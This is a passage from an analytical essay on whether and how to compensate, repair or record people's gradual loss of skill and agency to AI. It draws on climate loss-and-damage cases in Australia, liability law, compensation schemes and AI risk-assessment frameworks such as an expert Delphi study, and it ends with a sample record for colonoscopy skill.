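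The High Court called the figure of A$1.3 million a social judgment about what Australians today would consider fair, and asked only whether it was clearly wrong. The steps above don't determine the figure, so another judge could have chosen a noticeably different sum on the same evidence. The award doesn't commit the court to the view that money can replace a connection to land. If the judges had refused to name a sum because the loss was beyond price, the two peoples would have received nothing for it.

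### Two claims from the Torres Strait

Two claims about climate change and culture concern the low-lying Torres Strait Islands, between Australia and Papua New Guinea. In *Billy v Australia*, eight islanders complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. In 2022 the Committee found that Australia had violated their right to private life, family and home, and their right as a minority to enjoy their culture. It based this finding on Australia's delay in providing protections such as sea walls, rather than on its emissions.

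The Committee did not find a violation of the right to life, because it thought Australia still had time to protect or relocate the islanders. It called on Australia to compensate them, consult them about their needs and keep their communities safe. It did not name a sum, and Australian courts do not enforce its findings.

In the other claim, Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai, Elders from the islands of Boigu and Saibai, sued the national government in an Australian court in 2021 on behalf of all Torres Strait Islanders. They argued that the government had been negligent in setting weak emissions targets and in funding sea walls slowly and unpredictably. They wanted compensation for the loss of Ailan Kastom, the islanders' customs, traditions and beliefs. Floods had damaged burial grounds, and ceremonial foods were becoming harder to find.

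In July 2025, Justice Michael Wigney dismissed the case. EDO, an Australian environmental law centre that did not act for either side, sets out his reasons:

- *Duty:* the government owed the islanders no duty of care, because courts cannot judge whether high-level policy on emissions or funding is reasonable.
- *Breach:* even if there had been a duty, the government would have met the standard of care, since it could weigh economic and political factors along with the science.
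- *Cause:* Australia's inadequate targets would have raised temperatures only very slightly, so they did not materially contribute to the harm.
- *Harm:* negligence law does not recognise the loss of Ailan Kastom as a kind of harm for which it awards compensation.

The Elders lost despite their evidence about the islands. Wigney wrote that they had "succeeded in establishing many of the factual allegations" behind their main claim, as The Irish Times' *Indigenous leaders in deepest pain imaginable as Australian court dismisses climate case* (2025) reports. In his view, the law of negligence "was not a suitable legal vehicle" for it.

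A higher court heard the Elders' appeal over four days in July 2026. According to Lang and Cosoleto's *‘Here before’*, one of the six grounds of appeal is that cultural harm is a loss of rights that the law should protect and remedy. The Australian Climate Case's *Stand with Uncle Paul and Uncle Pabai*, a page run by the Elders' supporters, still described the appeal as under way in early December 2026.

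### Why only one claim led to an award

The losses at Timber Creek and in the Torres Strait are similar because both concern a people's connection with a place, but the claims had very different legal foundations.

| Case | Legal basis | Who caused the loss? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Creek | A statute that grants compensation for extinguished title | The Northern Territory, by 53 identified acts | A$1.3 million for cultural loss |
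| *Billy* | A treaty right to culture | Australia, by failing to protect the islands in time | A finding and a call for compensation, without a sum |
| *Pabai* | Negligence | Emitters around the world, with Australia responsible for a small share | No award; appeal heard in July 2026 |

The Timber Creek claimants did not have to prove that the government had been careless, because Parliament had already required compensation for extinguishing native title. The same government had also carried out every act in the claim. The islanders had no comparable statute, so they had to persuade a judge to extend the law of negligence to a new duty and a new kind of harm.

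Responsibility is also hard to assign when a harm has many small causes. Suppose a sea wall protects a village from water up to 150 centimetres, and a storm tide reaches 160 centimetres. Climate change added 20 of those centimetres, and a hundred countries' emissions contributed 0.2 each. If one country had emitted nothing, the water would still have reached 159.8 centimetres and flooded the village, but if none of them had, it would have stopped at 140. Each country could therefore truthfully say that the flood would have happened anyway, although together they caused it.

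The Human Rights Committee partly avoided this problem by asking what Australia had done to protect the islands. A government can be responsible for failing to build a sea wall even if it caused very little of the sea-level rise.

### Liability between states

In 2015, governments decided that Article 8 of the Paris Agreement gives no basis for liability or compensation, but they left open whether other rules of international law might. Several Pacific states, including Tuvalu and Nauru, formally declared that they did not give up any claims under those rules by joining the Agreement.

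In July 2025, eight days after Wigney's judgment, the International Court of Justice said in an advisory opinion that states have duties to protect the climate under both the climate treaties and general international law. A state that breaches them may owe full reparation to states it has injured, and the climate treaties do not displace this rule. An injured state would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the harm. The Court acknowledged that this is harder with climate change than with local pollution, but not impossible.

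Reparation in international law already takes forms similar to payment, repair and record. Compensation is money for damage that cannot be undone, restitution restores what existed before, and satisfaction can be an apology or a public acknowledgement. The opinion is not binding and did not order any state to pay, but it weakens the argument that the 2015 decision settled the matter.

### The fund after the Antalya conference

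The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which governments agreed to create in 2022, does not assign fault. Countries contribute voluntarily, and grant applicants do not have to prove who caused their losses. By the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, governments had pledged US$822 million, but the Fund had not yet paid anything out, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026).

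Requests to the Fund far exceed the money available. In its first round, the Fund received 176 requests from 119 countries for about US$2.8 billion. FRLD (2026), the Fund's own account of its July meeting, reports that its board raised funding for this start-up phase from US$250 million to US$342 million. That would pay for roughly 21 requests of the average size, about US$16 million. The board planned to approve the first grants in December 2026.

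Floods in Nepal in August 2026 killed more than 1,400 people and left another 5,000 missing. In October the board held its first extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside US$20 million for Nepal, plus US$1.6 million in fees. Grist's *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing* puts the cost of rebuilding at more than US$4.8 billion, so the grant would cover about 0.4 per cent of it.

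In Antalya, developing countries asked for rules that would allow rapid payments after future disasters. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, reports that negotiators removed the proposal from the text because governments disagreed too widely. The adopted decision only encourages the board to learn from its experience, including its response to Nepal. A sentence about the importance of adequate and predictable resources was also removed.

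The Fund's mandate includes non-economic losses, and the Lowy Institute calls it the only multilateral fund with such a mandate. It reserves at least half of its start-up money for small island states and the least developed countries, but appears to have no such minimum for non-economic loss. The usual project funding is also poorly suited to these losses. In Bangladesh, for example, communities report more skin disease as water becomes saltier and temperatures rise. Because many people there consider lighter skin more attractive, some families keep affected girls indoors and marry them off younger. The Lowy Institute doubts that anyone could turn this into a project with a fixed budget, milestones and numerical targets.

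### Developers, adopters and workers

Compensating people for lost agency would require deciding who owes whom. The emitters and victims of climate change overlap, since nearly everyone burns some fuel, but the Torres Strait Islanders have clearly contributed little to warming and stand to lose a great deal from it.

With AI, one person can easily be both responsible for a loss and harmed by it. Suppose a solicitor who is a partner in her firm chooses an AI system, makes more money with it and gradually forgets how to draft a lease. If the firm had to compensate her, she would pay part of the compensation herself. But her trainee never chose the system and earns no share of the profits. The company that developed the system profits from both of them, but may not know that the firm has stopped training people to draft.

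Courts have sometimes allowed claims for harm with many possible causes. In 1980, California's Supreme Court heard a claim from women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that many companies sold to prevent miscarriage. The daughters could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. If the same rule applied to three AI companies that supplied 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the systems in law firms, a trainee with a proven loss of £10,000 would receive £5,000, £3,000 and £2,000 from them.

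But the companies had all sold essentially the same drug, while AI systems with the same purpose can have very different effects, as Bastani and colleagues found with their two chat interfaces. Dividing the bill by market share would charge the makers of harmful and harmless systems at the same rate.

### Non-material harm in AI law

The European Union's AI Act acknowledges harm that has no price. One of its recitals, the introductory statements that explain the law's purpose, says that AI may cause "material or immaterial" harm, including psychological and societal harm. Recitals can help judges interpret a law, but they don't give anyone a right to payment. The Act does give people a right to an explanation of some important decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. For the woman whose benefit claim a town rejects without giving a reason, an explanation would be closer to repair than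 to compensation.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does provide for payment. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. They can also claim for the non-material consequences of this damage, such as pain, if national law allows.

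A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could therefore claim compensation, but a doctor who forgot how to diagnose without it probably could not, because loss of skill is not on the list. The doctor would also have to show that the software was defective, and software can weaken a skill without any defect. Better software may weaken it faster, because doctors have less reason to practise when the system rarely makes mistakes.

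European data protection law comes closer to compensating lost control. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about a Facebook data leak, that losing control over one's personal data can itself be non-material damage, even if nobody misuses the data. The court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation. Control over personal data is much narrower than control over one's life or work, but the case shows that judges can compensate someone for losing control even without a financial loss.

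### Compensation schemes for AI

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) comes closest to a plan for worldwide AI compensation. It looks for models in other fields, such as the schemes that international bodies set up during the COVID-19 pandemic to compensate people injured by vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove that a manufacturer was at fault, so people in countries with weak courts could also receive money.

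Another model is compensation for nuclear accidents. A 1957 American law required reactor operators to buy private insurance, and the government guaranteed compensation for damage above the insurance limit. If the insurance stopped at US$60 million and an accident caused US$100 million in damage, the government would cover the other US$40 million.

Tran sees a political objection to copying either model, because vaccines protect the public while companies develop AI mostly for profit. If governments paid for the damage, taxpayers would bear the losses while companies kept the gains, and developers might take less care. Tran outlines what a global system might contain but does not propose a specific institution, partly because governments that compete over AI are unlikely to agree on one.

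Neither model fits lost agency well, because a vaccine injury follows a dose on a known date and a reactor accident has a time and place. Tran discusses gradual and diffuse harms, including the erosion of reliable knowledge, but notes that governments and companies have weak incentives to deal with them. Tran's analysis also covers only third parties, meaning people other than a system's developers, owners and deployers. It would include a client who received a bad lease but not the solicitor who chose AI for her firm.

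### When causes are diffuse and adoption is partly chosen

People can be compensated for slow damage that has several causes. Noise at work destroys hearing over many years, often across several employers, and most people took those jobs willingly. Even so, Britain pays a benefit for occupational deafness to people who have worked for at least ten years in certain noisy jobs and have lost at least 50 decibels of hearing in each ear. They do not have to show which employer caused the damage.

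Compensation for occupational deafness works because doctors know what normal hearing is, can measure how much of it someone has lost, and know which jobs cause deafness. Nobody has comparable knowledge about most professional skills. The Polish and Norwegian studies of colonoscopy do not even settle whether experienced doctors lose skill. A general right to compensation for lost agency would therefore be premature. It would also be hard to justify making someone else pay when people freely chose to delegate.

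A legislature could create a narrower right, as Australia's parliament did for native title. When an employer orders staff to use AI for every draft, it is clear who gave the order and when, so a law could require the employer to pay for regular practice without AI. A firm with 40 solicitors who each practised for three days a year, at £400 a day, would pay £48,000 a year. Nobody would have to put a price on the skill or prove how much of it each solicitor had lost.

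Such a law would not help freelance translators, who have no employer ordering them to use AI but use it because their rivals do. A levy on AI subscriptions in their trade could fund practice and training for anyone who wanted them. Like the climate fund, the levy would not require proof of fault, but companies would have to pay it, so it would not depend on donors' goodwill. It would also take money from translators who are happy to rely on AI, so justifying it would require better evidence that translators as a whole are losing something they will miss.

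Repair and prevention are therefore easier to require than payment when a harm has many causes, because a government can assign the duty to whoever is able to act. The Human Rights Committee took this approach to the sea walls. A council that can no longer explain its housing list should restore that ability, whether the developer, a former manager or its own staff were most to blame.

Recording a loss requires even less agreement. A water company that counts the operators who can no longer run its plant by hand can include both those who gladly gave up the skill and those whose managers made them stop practising, and it doesn't have to blame anyone. However, people can ignore a record. Wigney accepted that climate change was already harming the Torres Strait but gave the islanders no remedy. His findings of fact may still help them in a later case or in an argument with the government over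 the next sea wall.

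## Recording lost agency in AI risk assessments

Court findings stay on file even when no remedy follows, but there is no obvious place to record findings about lost agency. The most likely place is the risk assessments that companies, governments and researchers already make for AI. However, many of these assessments deal with incidents, and people can lose a skill without any incident occurring.

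### Probability times severity

An event-based risk model multiplies the probability of each possible incident by its severity. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and to spend most on those with the greatest expected harm. A hospital whose doctors use AI to examine the bowel might have a model with two lines (the figures are invented):

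- the system fails for a day: 0.2 a year × £50,000 = £10,000 a year
- hackers steal patient records: 0.01 a year × £4 million = £40,000 a year

The managers can easily see that they should worry more about the hackers. They also want to add a third line because the doctors may be losing the ability to find growths without AI. They need the probability that this will happen within the year, but a gradual loss doesn't happen on a particular date. If they treat the loss as certain and enter a probability of 1, the result depends entirely on the severity, and there is no agreed price for a slight decline in a doctor's ability to notice growths.

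They also don't know whether the decline will level off next year or continue until none of the doctors can work unaided. One manager might enter a single year's decline, which looks trivial, while another enters everything the doctors could lose in twenty years, which looks alarming.

An indirect solution is to adjust the first line for the doctors' skill. If a failed system costs £50,000 when every doctor can work without it but £300,000 when half of them can't, the expected cost rises from £10,000 to £60,000 a year as skill declines. This improves the assessment only if somebody tests the doctors, and nothing in the model prompts managers to do so. The line also omits the skill's value on days when the system works, such as helping doctors notice its mistakes.

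### What existing schemes record

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a series of events, which leaves room for slow losses. But the only harms that qualify are damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A doctor who can no longer work without AI has not clearly suffered any of these.

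Her lost skill might instead count as an AI hazard, the OECD's term for something that could plausibly lead to an incident. But that classification treats the loss only as a possible cause of some other harm, as if the UN climate process recorded the loss of a tradition only when that loss made a flood more dangerous.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm from intangible harm. Its framework also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that might occur, according to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). Non-economic losses can be tangible. Death, for example, is a tangible harm and one of the main non-economic losses in the UN list. A lost skill is hard to classify as tangible or intangible because people cannot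 see it but can measure it with a test.

Abercrombie and colleagues thought that most existing lists of AI harms served officials and specialists, and wanted one that the public could use. From June 2023, more than 25 volunteers worked from over 1,500 cases in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database. They labelled cases separately, compared the labels and revised the definitions where they disagreed. The final list had nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

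The list focuses by design on near-term risks and documented harms. This kept it practical, but it favours harms that somebody has already noticed and reported. A wrongful arrest based on faulty facial recognition makes the news, but a slight decline over a year in how well a hospital's doctors work unaided probably doesn't.

The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories, one of which is "loss of human agency and autonomy". This category covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions in ways that diminish human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled".

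This is the closest match to lost agency among these schemes, but it has two weaknesses as a basis for records. Because the definition begins with delegation, an assessor could report a loss wherever AI makes important decisions, even if people could easily take those decisions back. The definition also suits individuals better than institutions. An assessor might instead record a council's inability to explain its housing list under "lack of transparency or interpretability", a separate category that includes the inability to identify and correct errors.

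### The Delphi study of 272 experts

To find out which of the 24 categories of risk are serious, Saeri and colleagues conducted a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel that included risk managers from large companies, staff of AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers.

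Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in the loss of agency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, based on how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take additional precautions against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective ones.

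The table gives four of the ten areas of harm that define the levels, in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under US$10,000 | Minor inconveniences at most | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | US$10,000 to US$1 million | Significant restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference |
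| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | US$1 million to US$100 million | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | US$100 million to US$10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | US$100 billion or more | Abolition of rights across continents | Global democratic collapse |

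The other six areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment and privacy. Agency is not one of the ten, although a loss of institutional control could sometimes count as damage to rights or democratic norms. The risk to the welfare of AI systems had no area either. Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the human rights column for it, found that they struggled to do so, and left those ratings out of the main figures.

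An expert who rates a loss of agency as "severe" puts it on the same level as a financial loss of at least US$100 million, or as many as a million deaths, although the scale has no formula for converting agency into money or deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

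Some experts seem to have converted lost agency into deaths or financial losses themselves. One explained a rating for lost agency by writing that uses of AI that erode agency had already caused losses of more than US$10,000. Another put the chance of severe harm at 10 per cent, mainly because emotional reliance on chatbots had been linked to suicide. The scale has a place for suicides and financial losses, but no line for a doctor who can no longer work alone.

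Loss of agency was not among the five most severe risks, so its average severity without additional precautions was at most 3.44 out of 5, the figure for fifth-ranked false information. With precautions, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe from lost agency was between 5 and 10 per cent, because all 24 risks were above 5 per cent and loss of agency was not among the five that remained above 10.

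These numbers do not measure how much agency people will have lost by 2030. A catastrophe can mean a million deaths, so an expert might have been imagining another disaster that people failed to prevent because they had stopped thinking for themselves. The average severity is also hard to interpret. An expert who is certain of "substantial" harm and one who splits her points equally between "minor" and "severe" both produce an average of 3. The first might expect a loss of US$10 million, while the second sees an even chance of US$100,000 or US$1 billion, which averages about US$500 million.

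Saeri and colleagues also warn that the levels may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, a neighbouring category, ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by severity. This gap is only a hint that experts worry about harms the scale doesn't capture, because the two questions went to different groups for each risk.

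The short rating period is also a problem. One expert chose agency as a top concern because the best chances of avoiding the worst outcomes might come in the next five years, even if people neglect the problem then. A rating that stops in 2030 would give little weight to outcomes that become likely before then but happen later.

### The level of agency and the chance of losing it for good

A severity score combines how much people lose with whether they can get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the two, using H(t) for people's influence at time t, on the scale from 0 to 1, and Q for the probability that they will avoid permanently losing that influence, given some sudden or gradual hazardous process. The probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q.

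The paper is about humanity as a whole and estimates neither quantity. Two hypothetical countries show why both are useful. Officials in the first rely on AI for most decisions, but they practise making them without it, and schools still teach the necessary skills. Officials in the second rely on AI less, but they have closed the training courses and thrown away the old records.

| | Present influence (H) | Chance of avoiding permanent loss (Q) | Chance of permanent loss (1 − Q) |
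|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 0.5 | 0.98 | 2% |
| Second country | 0.8 | 0.80 | 20% |

The second country is ten times as likely as the first to lose its influence permanently, but the first looks worse off if only present influence is measured. An incident register might have no entries for either country.

The paper also divides the probability of a permanent disaster into two parts. Here a permanent disaster means human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent loss of agency:

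P(permanent disaster) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q after a catastrophe) + P(permanent disaster without a catastrophe)

In this equation, Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a probability of 2 per cent and Q is 90 per cent. The first part is then 0.2 per cent. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that people lose their agency gradually and permanently without any catastrophe, the total is 1.2 per cent, and five-sixths of it comes from the second part. An event-based model that listed only catastrophes would omit that part. Under the paper's definitions, an analyst can leave it out only by explicitly assuming that it is zero.

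This adds clarity but doesn't provide a measurement. H has no calibrated scale, and nobody can observe Q directly. People who have not recovered by a certain date may still recover later, so an assessor would have to argue from the means of recovery that remain, such as teachers, records and the legal power to change the system. An estimate of Q over ten years also can't be compared with one over a century.

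### A record for one profession

A record of lost agency could include both how much agency people have now and their prospects of recovering what they lost. The form below is an illustration, not a UN document. It borrows several ideas from the climate literature, including the baseline, attribution to a cause and reversibility. The entries are about doctors who perform colonoscopies, who are a good test because researchers have measured their unaided work. They draw on the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues and the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues.

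| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is lost | The ability to find adenomas during a colonoscopy without AI |
| By whom | Possibly 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, and their patients when AI is unavailable |
| Baseline | Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI arrived |
| Present level | Last measured at 22.4%, in the three months after AI arrived |
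| Trend | Unknown, because two periods cannot show whether the decline continued |
| Reversibility | Unknown for these doctors. Experienced doctors in Norway were close to their original rate after they stopped using AI |
| Share attributable to AI | Unknown, and possibly none |
| Evidence | One before-and-after study of 1,443 examinations |
| Dissent | The patients differed between the two periods, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss |

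The result suggests that tracking lost agency across whole professions would be difficult. Three of the nine entries are unknown even for a group that researchers have studied unusually closely, and the record covers only four centres. The unknown entries are still useful because they show which studies would be worth funding.

The share attributable to AI, for example, requires similar centres that did not introduce the system. Suppose their detection rate had fallen by 2 percentage points over the same months, perhaps because younger patients were coming in. The estimate for the Polish centres would then be

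share attributable to AI = (6 − 2) ÷ 6, or about two-thirds

This assumes that the rates would have fallen equally without AI, which may be wrong.

The dissent field should distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Saeri and colleagues found both in their panel. They consider disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk largely factual, so better evidence could resolve it, whereas disagreement about who is responsible depends largely on moral views. Whether the Polish patients differed enough to explain the decline is a factual question. More examinations would not settle whether it matters that a doctor can't work without AI if AI is nearly always available, because that depends on values.

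### Objections to the record

The same loss could easily appear several times. A doctor's declining skill might count as lost agency, as overreliance, and as "devaluation of human effort", which are three separate categories in the MIT repository. If she then misses a cancer during an outage, the incident register would include that too. The repository reduces this problem by listing each risk only under its most relevant category, and keepers of these records could do the same. They should also describe the declining skill without pricing it, and enter the missed cancer only in the register, so that nobody adds the weakness and its consequences together.

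Assessors may also measure only what is easy to measure. Hospitals can calculate detection rates from data they already have, but it is much harder to test whether a doctor would overrule the system when it is wrong. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some of their experts may have concentrated on financial harm for a similar reason. Assessors could list the abilities they haven't tested and mark each one "not measured", so that nobody mistakes missing data for a finding of no loss. This would only partly solve the problem, since most readers will probably remember the detection rate and forget what wasn't measured.

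People with a stake in the result could also manipulate it. A developer could propose a test with large, obvious growths that every doctor finds. An opponent of AI could choose each doctor's best month as the baseline. If a doctor usually finds adenomas in 28 per cent of examinations but found them in 31 per cent in their best month, a current rate of 27 per cent is a loss of 1 point from the usual rate or 4 points from the best month. Doctors might do badly on purpose if a low score earned them paid time to practise.

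Abercrombie and colleagues note that developers and users of AI have little incentive to publicise problems that could expose them to legal or financial trouble. Hospitals that keep these records voluntarily may therefore have the least to hide. It would help to fix the test and baseline in advance, as with an agency's metrics, and to let an outsider run the test. People can still dispute how much of the loss is due to AI, because that depends on which centres the assessor considers similar.

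The most serious objection is that a list of losses makes useful technology look harmful. An expert quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* defends counting losses even if AI is "beneficial on net". If 200 graphic designers who each earned US$50,000 lose a year's work, they lose US$10 million, however much everyone else gains. This is a good reason to record the designers' loss, but it doesn't justify leaving out the gains.

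The form should therefore have a tenth field that records benefits separately instead of subtracting them from the loss. A health minister who saw only the Polish figures might ban a system that helps inexperienced doctors find more growths, as AI did in the Norwegian trial.

### Adding thresholds to an event-based model

A simpler alternative is to treat the gradual loss as an event. The hospital could define an incident as its doctors' unaided detection rate falling below some minimum. It could then estimate the probability of that incident and the cost of retraining, and add them as a line in its existing model.

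Thresholds can also compel action, whereas recording a decline in a doctor's score doesn't oblige anyone to act. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would probably make precautions compulsory.

The weakness is that whether a fall counts as an incident depends on where the managers set the minimum. The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in Poland would be an incident with a minimum of 25 per cent, but not with a minimum of 20 per cent. With a minimum of 30 per cent, it would not be a new incident, because the doctors would already have been below the minimum before AI arrived. A record would show a fall of 6 percentage points in all three cases.

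A threshold can also trigger action too late. A hospital might have 20 doctors who can work safely without AI and a rule that it must retrain staff if the number falls below 12. If two doctors lose the ability each year, the rule doesn't trigger retraining until the fifth year. By then the hospital has to retrain nine or ten people, perhaps after the best teachers have retired. A yearly record would have shown the decline after the first year, when only two doctors needed practice.

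Thresholds work best where people know how much skill is enough. A water company that needs ten operators to run its plant by hand can set a sensible minimum. Nobody has a comparable number for how many officials must understand a housing list, or for how much people should keep using their own judgment, so a threshold for either would be largely arbitrary.

Both approaches require the same test of unaided work, which is likely to be the main expense. A hospital that pays for the test every year to check a threshold can publish the full results for almost nothing extra. It could also act on them before they fall to the threshold, for example by requiring practice sessions whenever the number of doctors who pass falls two years in a row.
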